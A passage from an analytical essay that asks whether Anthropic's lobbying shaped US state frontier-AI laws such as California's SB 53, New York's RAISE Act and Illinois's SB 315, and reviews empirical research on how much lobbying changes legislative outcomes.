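Jack Clark then criticised the bill on X. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported him as saying that Anthropic had not reached an official position. He thought some key definitions were too broad and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short. He also feared that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill applied only to developers spending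 more than $100 million on computing power, that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents.

Other opponents went much further. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the Chamber of Progress said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, and both the group and CCIA asked Hochul to veto it. Bores said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out. A group the firm backed reportedly planned to spend more than $100,000 campaigning against this and other AI bills in the state.

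Hochul didn't act until December. Her opening offer was to replace the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors refused, and the two sides seemed stuck before they reached a compromise built on California's text:

| Issue | The bill as passed | Hochul's proposal | The compromise |
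| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What developers must report | Incidents, including threats they believe to be imminent | Incidents that have definitely happened | Incidents they reasonably believe have happened |
| Unsafe models | Developers may not release them | No such ban | No such ban |
| Which companies the law covers | Depends on the cost of computing power | Depends on revenue | Depends on revenue |

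The compromise also created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Legislators introduced the rewrite on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

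Clark therefore got a good part of what he wanted. Fines fell, the definition of a reportable incident narrowed, and the law moved closer to the transparency rules that Anthropic preferred. He lost on the 72-hour deadline. His gains are weak evidence that he influenced the result, because much louder lobbies wanted the same changes or worse. Axios reports that technology lobbyists negotiated the move towards SB 53 by arguing that states should have uniform rules.

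Anthropic may have affected the RAISE Act more through its help with SB 53 in California than through anything Clark wrote. Hochul used SB 53's text to weaken the stricter New York bill, so if SB 53 needed Anthropic's help to pass, critics could count that weakening as damage the company helped cause. But without a milder law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and then Anthropic's help in California would also have saved a law in New York. The answer depends on what Hochul would have done without SB 53, which she has had no reason to disclose.

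The RAISE Act's critics became supportive after Hochul signed it. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them", according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's position after the signing would list the act among the bills the company backed.

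### Audits in Illinois and evaluators in Massachusetts

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability even if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its lobbyists, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). A month later both companies were supporting a different bill, SB 315.

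Legislators announced SB 315 on May 13, and the Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, according to CNHI. The House passed it unanimously the following week. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Pritzker had by then said he would sign it. He signed it on July 6, and Anthropic sent representatives to the ceremony.

The Illinois law largely follows California's and New York's, but it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither other state requires this. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says that New York required a single audit when a developer first qualified, but this seems to be a mistake or to describe an earlier text. Legislators kept the audits despite TechNet's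 objection that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments without national standards.

OpenAI's support may also have mattered more than Anthropic's because it was more surprising. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* suggested that the bill benefited when an influential participant abruptly switched to backing it. OpenAI fits that description, since it had recently been promoting the liability shield. One of its representatives also told an Illinois senate committee in April that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a de facto national direction. On that view, OpenAI gained from a third state adopting nearly the same rules, even if they came with audits.

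In Massachusetts the two companies have split again. In July the state Senate added rules for frontier AI to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days and that the findings would be public, although the state could not use them to halt development. These evaluators would judge the model itself, whatever the developer's safety framework says, whereas Illinois's auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures. *Senate No. 3224*, one of the Massachusetts Senate's texts, also requires annual audits like those in Illinois and a risk report that developers must update at least every 180 days.

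Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the bill's reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared Illinois's audits to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. In August OpenAI wrote to the legislators in charge asking them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Google also opposes the bill, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* notes. CCIA and SIIA (2026) repeated TechNet's unsuccessful argument from Illinois that nobody has yet set standards for such audits or for the people who carry them out.

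On July 8, the House voted 148–2 to pass its own version of the economic bill, which had no rules for frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that a committee of six legislators from both houses has been trying to reconcile the versions since July 30. If the two houses don't agree on a text by January 5, 2027, the whole bill dies.

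### The federal moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies were pushing for the ban, according to Transformer. Amodei opposed it in a June New York Times essay. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", though he found the motive understandable. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

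Of the six cases, this is the clearest defeat for the rest of the industry, and Anthropic was on the winning side. But many others also opposed the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators had written to Congress against it, Republican senators such as Marsha Blackburn had resisted it, and a poll found that half of Republican voters opposed it and under a third supported it. The vote is a poor measure of how close the contest was, because the moratorium's supporters voted to remove it once it was clear they had lost. Amodei's essay may have helped some senators argue that not all AI companies wanted the moratorium, but nobody seems to have named a senator whose vote it changed.

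The idea of federal preemption has survived. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state laws but also let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic's own leaked draft proposed a similar trade. The company therefore opposed a ban in 2025 that offered nothing in exchange, and it should not be counted as an opponent of federal preemption in general.

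### Testing the claim against the cases

Anthropic did well in the five of six cases that are settled. It got the outcome it favoured on SB 53, SB 315 and the moratorium, and part of what Clark wanted on the RAISE Act. It lost only on SB 1047, where its preference was weak. The trade groups did worse. They defeated SB 1047 and softened two other bills, but failed to remove the audits in Illinois and lost on the moratorium.

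This would be impressive if a simpler explanation didn't fit even better. Suppose politicians in 2025 and 2026 wanted transparency rules for AI developers, and rejected anything much stricter or much laxer:

| Prediction | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic gets what it favours | Wrong | Right | Partly right | Right | Right |
| The trade groups get what they favour | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
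| Moderate transparency rules win | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The third prediction has an unfair advantage, because it is easy to find a rule that fits five cases once their outcomes are known. But it fits them without any reference to Anthropic. A company whose preferences happen to be close to the average legislator's will often get the outcome it wants, whether or not it lobbies.

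The sample is also too small to show much. Four of the state bills have reached a governor. Anthropic fully backed two of them, and both became law. One of the other two was vetoed. If that veto had been assigned at random, both bills Anthropic backed would still have become law half of the time. Even a perfect record, in which governors signed the two bills it backed and vetoed the other two, would happen by chance one time in six. With three backed bills and three others, a perfect record would happen by chance one time in 20, the level at which many researchers begin to take a pattern seriously.

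The sample also leaves out bills that died early. Amodei says that Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. The last four states had no law like SB 53 when Illinois became the third state to enact one. If the company put serious effort into the bills there, its record is much worse than two out of two, and the table looks good partly because successful bills get more attention.

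Anthropic also chooses which bills to endorse. Suppose it backs only bills that already have a 90% chance of becoming law and stays out of those with a 50% chance. Its bills would then succeed 40 percentage points more often than the others even if its support had no effect. SB 53 fits this pattern, since Anthropic endorsed it after legislators had cut the bill's most contested parts and when at least one informed observer already expected it to become law. Illinois's SB 315 may fit too, since few legislators voted against it. The Massachusetts proposal doesn't, because Anthropic is backing it against other large developers and without a commitment from the House or the governor.

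Softening a bill makes it harder to tell whether an endorsement led to the signature, because softening can cause both. The cuts to SB 53 made it easier for Anthropic to support and for Newsom to sign, so the endorsement and signature would occur together even if Newsom never read the endorsement. To separate the endorsement's effect from that of the cuts, a researcher would need two equally strict bills, one with Anthropic's support and one without.

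The cases are also not independent. The RAISE Act's sponsors learned from SB 1047, and so did Anthropic, which cited the lessons of that bill when it endorsed SB 53. Hochul copied SB 53, Illinois built on both laws, and OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. One success in California may have led to the next two, so the rows in the table are not all separate tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for the whole series if it was decisive for SB 53, but otherwise the later laws add little to the case for crediting it.

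SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, governor and legislature, but they differed in other important ways. SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements, followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, and faced far fewer registered opponents. Any of these differences could explain why he signed it.

The cleanest comparison is between New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, on a single provision. A requirement for independent audits failed in New York but survived in Illinois. Both laws follow California's model, Democratic governors signed them within seven months of each other, and technology trade groups resisted both. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois requirement "crucial" to the law. Anthropic had criticised the New York bill and supported the Illinois one, so the difference is at least in the direction Anthropic's supporters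 would expect.

Three other things differed. OpenAI also supported SB 315, so the comparison can at best show what the two companies achieved together. Hochul had wanted to copy California's law, which had no audits, whereas Pritzker was willing to go further. Illinois legislators acted after two large states had passed similar laws without driving the industry away, which made one extra requirement look less risky. Clark's public complaints about the RAISE Act didn't mention audits, so there is no sign that he got them removed.

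The outcome in Massachusetts could help separate the two companies' influence, since the committee can keep the evaluator proposal in full only by overriding OpenAI's objections. If it instead cuts the proposal back to annual audits on the Illinois model, OpenAI will get what it asked for in August. Neither result would be conclusive. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, sits on the committee and could save them without help from any company. The whole bill could also fail over housing or some other dispute, which would not be evidence of either company's influence. In early December one of the House's negotiators said that legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in such committees.

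## What statistical studies and experiments find about lobbying

Six measures are too few to show how much difference one company's support makes. Political scientists and economists have followed lobbies across hundreds of policies, and in a few experiments they randomly chose which legislators a lobbyist would contact. None of this research concerns AI, but it suggests what to expect of a lobby before looking at the details of a particular case. Statisticians call such an expectation a prior, the starting probability in Bayes' rule.

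### Who wins in Washington

Famous cases of lobbying are a biased sample because people remember the successes. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years. Everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue counted as one "side", whether or not they worked together.

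Lobbies that wanted change usually failed. Policy stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Most of the changes that did occur were large, with 27 significant and 13 modest. Reviewing the book, Yackee (2010) asked whether change on 40% of issues in four years really shows a bias towards the status quo. But even at that rate, someone who wanted a new policy had less than an even chance of seeing any change.

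Money did little to predict which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. They attribute less than 5% of the difference between success and failure to resources.

One reason is that a strong push attracts strong opposition, so the sides were usually well matched. They were badly mismatched on only 19 issues. The defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they were much richer. When the challengers were much richer, policy changed on five issues out of twelve, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Money had a somewhat larger effect in a statistical model that held other factors constant. In that model, a challenging side at the 80th percentile of resource advantage had a 32% chance of getting some change within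 two years, compared with 17% at the 20th percentile, but this difference had disappeared after four years.

The president mattered much more. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration stayed out or agreed with them, but a 29% chance if the administration wanted change. Some of this difference may come from presidents joining fights they expect to win. The nearest equivalent in a state is the governor, whose veto gives even more control over a single bill.

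The book's method could miss a single company's influence. It treats officials' support as a resource, but Yackee asks whether that support is instead something lobbies are trying to obtain. Suppose Anthropic's phone call and letter had persuaded Newsom to back a bill. A model that included both the governor's position and Anthropic's lobbying would attribute the result to the governor and leave out Anthropic's influence.

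The other weakness is that everyone on a side gets the same outcome. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) found in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* that the median side in the same data had eight major participants. The data can show that a side won, but not which participants were responsible.

### Small chances and large stakes

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) estimates how much lobbying spending changes the probability that a policy becomes law. The study covers 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. Kang tracked policies instead of bills because legislators often move a provision from one bill to another. For example, an energy bill containing a solar tax credit failed, but Congress put the credit into its bailout of the financial industry. Only 45 of the policies (8.4%)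 became law, and 72% never got out of committee.

Companies disclose how much they spend on lobbying in total but not how much they spend on each policy. Kang estimated the spending on each policy with a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend while taking their rivals' decisions into account. Kang assumed that each coalition keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring in no more than a dollar.

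Under these assumptions, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points. A coalition with no rivals would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Competition between supporters and opponents cancelled out about a fifth of lobbying's direct effect, so the average change was small mainly because the direct effect was itself weak.

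The lobbying still paid off, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. Raising the chance of getting $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million the lobbying cost. Kang puts the average return on lobbying at 137% to 152%. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby hard even if its lobbying will almost certainly make no difference. Anthropic's effort on SB 1047 shows that the company cared about the bill, but is poor evidence that its lobbying changed much.

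Kang's method deliberately ignores some differences in content. For example, it would treat a one-year extension of a tax credit and a three-year extension as the same policy, because both move the industry's position in the same direction. A lobby that got Congress to choose three years over one would have a large influence on content, but that influence would not appear in these results. Kang acknowledges this gap in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* and calls lobbying's effect on the content of legislation an important topic for future research.

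### Experiments on legislators

Lobbyists choose whom to contact, so a legislator who meets a lobbyist and then votes the lobbyist's way may have intended to vote that way all along. Random assignment solves this problem because legislators picked by coin toss to get a call should on average be no friendlier to the cause than the others.

Several such experiments show that constituents can influence legislators. The political scientist Daniel Bergan tested an email campaign aimed at New Hampshire state legislators and called its effect "substantial" in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a later experiment by Bergan and Rick Cole in Michigan, in which constituents phoned legislators to ask them to support a bill. Legislators who got at least one call were 11–12%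 more likely to support it, whatever their party and however safe their seat. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave half the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, according to an abstract reprinted by Washington Monthly.

These treatments give legislators information about what voters want, which is different from a developer's technical advice about what a law would do. The SEIU has members all over California, so it is much better placed than Anthropic to get people to call legislators.

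*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the four experiments closest to Anthropic's lobbying. Three lobbyists gave state legislators factual information about pending measures, and the researchers counted how many legislators then publicly supported them. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in their offices, and support meant cosponsoring a bill. In a northern state, a college's lobbyist, and later a trade association's president, emailed legislators about education funding, and support meant posting a tweet.

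| Lobbyist and year | Subject | Support without the information | Support with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | 16 bills on veterans | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College's lobbyist, 2016 | Two education programmes | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College's lobbyist, 2017 | The same two programmes | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Student aid | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the southern state, a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information, and 26.7% of them cosponsored the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staff member more than a lobbyist. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. By chance, the staff member was assigned more briefings on two popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was 4 percentage points with a standard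 error of 3.1, which could easily be luck. Their conclusion depends heavily on an earlier experiment with the same staff member, in which information raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

The experiments also do not rule out small effects. The adjusted estimate for the veterans' advocate was −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could be anything from about −5 to +3. An extra 3 points among 80 Assembly members would be two or three votes, which could decide a close bill.

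The experiments differ most from Anthropic's case in whom the lobbyists contacted and when. Camp and colleagues note that the bills' content was largely final when the lobbyists made contact, and that lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are drafting or amending a bill. In the northern state, the researchers had to exclude party leaders, whose decisions probably mattered most, because the college's lobbyist was unwilling to leave contact with them to chance. In California, the most important conversations were with Wiener, the appropriations committee and the governor's office, and no experiment has randomised access to people like them.

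Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' public positions when they talked to the legislators' staff over dinner, but not when they did so in the capitol building. Lobbyists' relationships may therefore matter more than the quality of their arguments.

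In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether officials are more willing to meet people they know are donors. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, that they were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times more often than in the others.

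The experiment is strong evidence that money buys access, but it did not test whether the meetings changed anything. The result also applies less to a leading AI developer, which can get access in other ways, such as through the EU's workshops for model providers.

### Helping legislators who already agree

It is odd that organisations keep paying lobbyists if lobbyists rarely change minds, and odder that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who are already on their side. It is also hard to explain lobbying as vote-buying when the sums are so small. One careful study of farm bills estimated that agricultural groups won votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

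Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer a different explanation. Legislators don't have time to pursue all their goals, because passing a bill takes research, drafting, negotiation and vote-counting. A lobbyist who does some of this work for free makes it easier for a legislator to pursue a goal they share. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, since it is only useful to a legislator who also puts in effort.

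Suppose an AI bill needs 60 hours of technical work, and the office of the legislator writing it can spare 40. Without help, the office drops the bill or writes a cruder one. If a company's engineers supply the other 20 hours, the office can finish the job. The help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, so a survey or an experiment on persuasion would find no effect. But the company has changed the bill if nobody else would have supplied those hours.

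This theory fits Anthropic's "technical assistance" on SB 53 well. Wiener already wanted a law on frontier AI, and he and Anthropic agreed on its basic form. The theory fits the company's letter on SB 1047 less well, because Anthropic was asking Wiener to give up parts of his own bill, which was persuasion or bargaining. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade or bargain, but think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon.

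In the data on the 98 federal issues, Hojnacki and colleagues classed 40% of the sides with at least two participants as fairly even mixtures of officials and outside organisations. Such teams make credit harder to assign. Hall and Deardorff point out that a legislator who gets help from a lobby will seem to be working for it while really working for himself. A critic who saw Wiener's staff using Anthropic's advice might wrongly conclude that the company was in charge.

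How much Anthropic's help mattered depends on who else could have provided it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and academics could all do research and suggest legal text. Only developers know in detail how they test their own models and what a reporting deadline would mean for their staff. In 2025 Anthropic was the large developer most willing to share such knowledge with the bill's author, so this part of its help was probably hard to replace.

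Hall and Deardorff's theory is about how hard legislators work, but help with drafting could easily affect what they write too. A bill's author who wants developers to report incidents may not care much whether they get 10 days or 15, and will often accept the figure a trusted adviser suggests. Advisers are most likely to have this kind of influence on details that the bill's author has no strong views about and that no other lobby is watching.

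### When one company breaks with its industry

An endorsement can also matter as information. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that developers could comply with a bill without serious harm. A trade group that opposes nearly every such bill tells the legislator almost nothing by opposing this one. Support from a company that would have to obey the law is more surprising and therefore more informative. Bayes' rule gives the following results for some invented probabilities:

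| What the legislator hears | Chance of hearing it if the bill is workable | Chance if it is unworkable | Legislator's new belief that it is workable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trade group opposes the bill | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| A safety group supports it | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| A developer supports it | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| A developer that expects the bill to hurt its rivals supports it | 40% | 30% | 57% |
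| A developer declines to support it | 60% | 90% | 40% |

How much legislators learn from a company's endorsement depends on its reputation. If they think Anthropic supports regulation out of conviction or to burden its competitors, they will learn less from its endorsement than from that of a company that usually resists regulation. The last row shows how Anthropic could also have hurt SB 1047. When a developer known for its concern about safety withholds support, a legislator may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the bill.

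Hall and Deardorff argue that such signals may add little because legislators already hear from committee staff, party leaders, colleagues and local contacts. That argument is weaker for a new technology in which few of those people have expertise.

Direct evidence about dissenting companies is scarce. Businesses often lobby against one another, and Baumgartner and colleagues found them on opposing sides of most of the issues in their study. In one case, car makers joined environmentalists in supporting rules to cut the sulphur in petrol, while oil refiners opposed them. The government adopted the rules, but a scientific report had already made the refiners' position hard to defend. The car makers were also asking the government to regulate the refiners, when the alternatives included redesigning their own engines. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was different because the law applied to Anthropic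 too.

The 2009 American Clean Energy and Security Act, a climate bill that failed, also divided business. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, researchers used lobbying records to compare companies that expected to gain from the bill with those that expected to lose, and found that the expected losers lobbied significantly more effectively. If this holds for AI, a developer that supports a bill has less effect than an equally active one that opposes it, and Anthropic would have needed to lobby more than its opponents to offset them.

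Safety groups and unions may not always need to split an industry to beat it. Baumgartner and colleagues found 16 issues on which business stood alone against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and lost seven. The political scientist Mark Smith found that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, mostly failed to get what it wanted on the issues it chose to fight. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) attributes this to the kind of issue the Chamber fights over. The Chamber can take a strong position only when nearly all its members agree, and an issue that unites all of business tends to unite its opponents too.

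### What spending figures leave out

Journalists often judge lobbies by their spending because companies have to disclose it. But the totals usually cover many policies at once, as Facebook's and Google's did in California in 2024. Federal reports list the bills a company lobbied on and a total amount, but they don't divide the money between bills, so even exact totals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google wouldn't show what each company spent on one AI proposal.

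The totals also omit testimony at public hearings, formal comments on proposed regulations and campaigns that urge citizens to contact their representatives, because the federal definition of lobbying excludes them, as Leech and colleagues explain. A public record of which organisations support or oppose each bill would be more useful for tracing influence, but few legislatures systematically publish one, according to *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022).

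A deeper problem is that lobbies spend most when they expect a hard fight. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on a bill that has a 90% chance of passing and $1 million on another, which raises that bill's chance from 20% to 30%. The company will usually win where it spent little and lose where it spent a lot. Someone who compared spending with results would think the million dollars was wasted or even did harm, although it raised the bill's chances by half.

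Political committees, which spend money on elections, are even harder to assess. They can influence legislators without spending anything, because an incumbent may avoid a vote that would bring a well-funded committee into the next campaign. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only donations to police who count only the guns robbers fire. A committee's budget also can't show whether it influenced a particular clause, because the committee spends the money supporting or attacking candidates, who vote on many other things.

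Spending is an especially poor measure of Anthropic's influence because its most plausible channels were a letter and a phone call to the governor, which cost very little, and a published safety policy, which doesn't count as lobbying.

### What to expect of one lobby

These studies support a low starting estimate of one participant's effect on whether a bill passes. In the 98-issue study, a large resource advantage raised a challenging side's chance of success by 15 percentage points. Dividing that equally among eight participants gives about 2 points each. This division is crude because some participants matter much more than others and their efforts may not simply add up.

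Kang's results give a similar figure after an adjustment. Most energy policies had almost no chance of becoming law, and a probability close to zero is hard to move. The increase that $3 million could buy, from 8.4% to 9.6%, multiplies the odds by about 1.16. The same multiplier would raise a 50% chance to about 54% and a 75% chance to about 78%. Lobbying may not multiply the odds equally at every starting probability, but for a bill like SB 53, applying this multiplier is more sensible than adding 1.2 points.

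A reasonable starting estimate, therefore, is that an ordinary lobby changes a serious bill's chance of passing by 1 to 5 percentage points. The estimate should be higher for a leading developer that breaks with its industry, because its support is rarer and harder to replace, but none of the studies measures how much higher. Ten points would be a generous guess, and it would still leave a 90% chance that the outcome would have been the same without the developer's support.

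The studies provide little basis for estimating a lobby's influence over a bill's content. Kang's method leaves out much of that content, and Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on measures whose text was nearly settled. Baumgartner and colleagues recorded partial changes but couldn't trace them to individual lobbies. Hall and Deardorff's theory and the small number of people involved in drafting both suggest that a technically skilled lobby has more influence over a bill's details than over its passage. This inference is based on how legislatures work, and there is little measurement to support it.

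This research neither confirms nor rules out the 30% starting probability in the earlier examples of Bayes' rule. Starting at 10% instead would lower the final probability for SB 53's 15-day deadline from 56% to 25%. Strong evidence about a particular clause, such as the committee's footnote to Anthropic's revenue threshold, is therefore much more useful than any general belief about how powerful lobbies are.

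Some of the findings also apply poorly to AI. Existing policy survived on most of the federal issues, but in only two of the five settled AI cases, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and when the Senate rejected the moratorium. Washington's lobbies were mostly contesting programmes that earlier fights had shaped, whereas states had almost no rules for frontier AI and voters were becoming more worried about it. Legislators writing the first law on a subject also have fewer experts to consult, which makes a developer's help more valuable than it would be on farm subsidies or student aid.

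The EU code resembles the cases in these studies even less. Its drafters were appointed experts without constituents or campaigns, so the experiments on voters and donors have little bearing on it. The idea of lobbying as free labour applies better, since the drafters had less than a year to write detailed rules for companies whose methods they knew mostly from the outside.

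## Turning the evidence into an estimate

Foundations that pay for advocacy have to judge whether it worked, often from the same kinds of evidence that exist about Anthropic. Some publish the formulas they use, but two experienced observers of advocacy think formulas are the wrong tool.

### How funders judge advocacy

In 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, then at the Roosevelt Institute, published *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Unlike a food bank, which can count the meals it serves each day, a campaign may achieve nothing visible for decades and then succeed within months. Teles and Schmitt compare the campaigns for US health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both lasted many years, had plenty of money and won over important businesses. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill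 never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt write that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", so the results are weak evidence of which campaign was better run.

Teles and Schmitt call it almost impossible to evaluate a single advocacy project. They advise funders to judge organisations over many years and projects, relying on people who know the politics well enough to weigh what biased informants tell them, as an intelligence analyst does. This advice suits a foundation deciding whether to renew a grant. It is less useful for deciding whether Anthropic made one bill, SB 53, possible, and a handful of bills is little evidence for judging the company's overall record.

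Other evaluators give judgment more structure. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework for rating a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. It could help someone estimate SB 53's chances, though not Anthropic's effect on them. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, comes closer to estimating that effect. The evaluator writes down each step by which an organisation was supposed to bring about a result, checks the evidence for each, considers rival explanations and then looks for more evidence on the weakest step. For SB 53, the steps might be that Anthropic endorsed the bill, Newsom's office noticed, Newsom worried less about harming the industry, and he signed. The third step is the weakest because there is no direct evidence for it. An evaluator using this method would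 therefore conclude that Anthropic plausibly contributed, but could not tell how much.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, does use numbers. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives its basic formula:

return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success / cost

When several funders support the same project, Coefficient Giving usually takes credit in proportion to its share of the cost. If it paid half the cost of a project worth $10 million, it counts $5 million. When it can't tell what the others spent, as often happens when several charities campaign for one policy, staff make a subjective estimate.

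Like the Shapley value, the cost rule keeps funders from claiming more than 100% of the credit between them, but it doesn't measure counterfactual influence. The funder in the example gets $5 million of credit whether the project would have collapsed without its money or gone ahead anyway. The rule would also give Anthropic almost no credit for SB 1047 or SB 53, because letters and phone calls cost little.

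Climate charities have published some of the most specific estimates. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, estimated that climate activism cuts emissions at a cost of $0.15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide equivalent. Its best case was $0.07 per ton. In its worst case, which it considered highly unlikely, activism *added* a ton for every $1.04 spent. For comparison, it cited an estimate by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, for the Clean Air Task Force, a group that lobbies policymakers directly. That estimate ranged from $0.03 to $5.50 per ton, a factor of about 180.

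Founders Pledge also says that its recommendations and grants since 2018 helped the Clean Air Task Force expand and attract other money. A claim about an organisation's budget is easier to check than a claim about a law, but the group might have found other donors anyway.

Coefficient Giving's staff log predictions about their grants, and Hickman reports that an internal review of about 1,000 of these predictions found only slight optimism. For example, things that staff considered about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate a bill's chances. But the review tested predictions about what would happen after a grant was made, and nobody can check a prediction about what would have happened without it.

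### The formula for one law

The effect of an endorsement on passage is

P(law with the endorsement) − P(law without it)

For SB 53, the obvious starting point is Dean Ball's forecast of roughly 75%, which may already have allowed for an endorsement. Let F be the forecast, q the chance that the forecaster gave to an endorsement, and Δ the endorsement's effect. Then

F = P(law without the endorsement) + q × Δ

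The chance with the endorsement can't exceed 100%, so Δ can be at most (1 − F)/(1 − q). With F at 75%, the limit is 25 points if Ball ruled out an endorsement and 50 points if he thought it had a 50% chance.

The effect on content is, for each provision, the change in its probability multiplied by its value, added up over all provisions. To combine the two effects, suppose the law as Newsom signed it is worth 100 points. If Anthropic had neither advised on the bill nor endorsed it, the text would have been worth 100 minus the effect on content, and would have had a lower chance of becoming law. Subtracting one expected value from the other gives

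total = 100 × effect on passage + P(law without Anthropic) × effect on content

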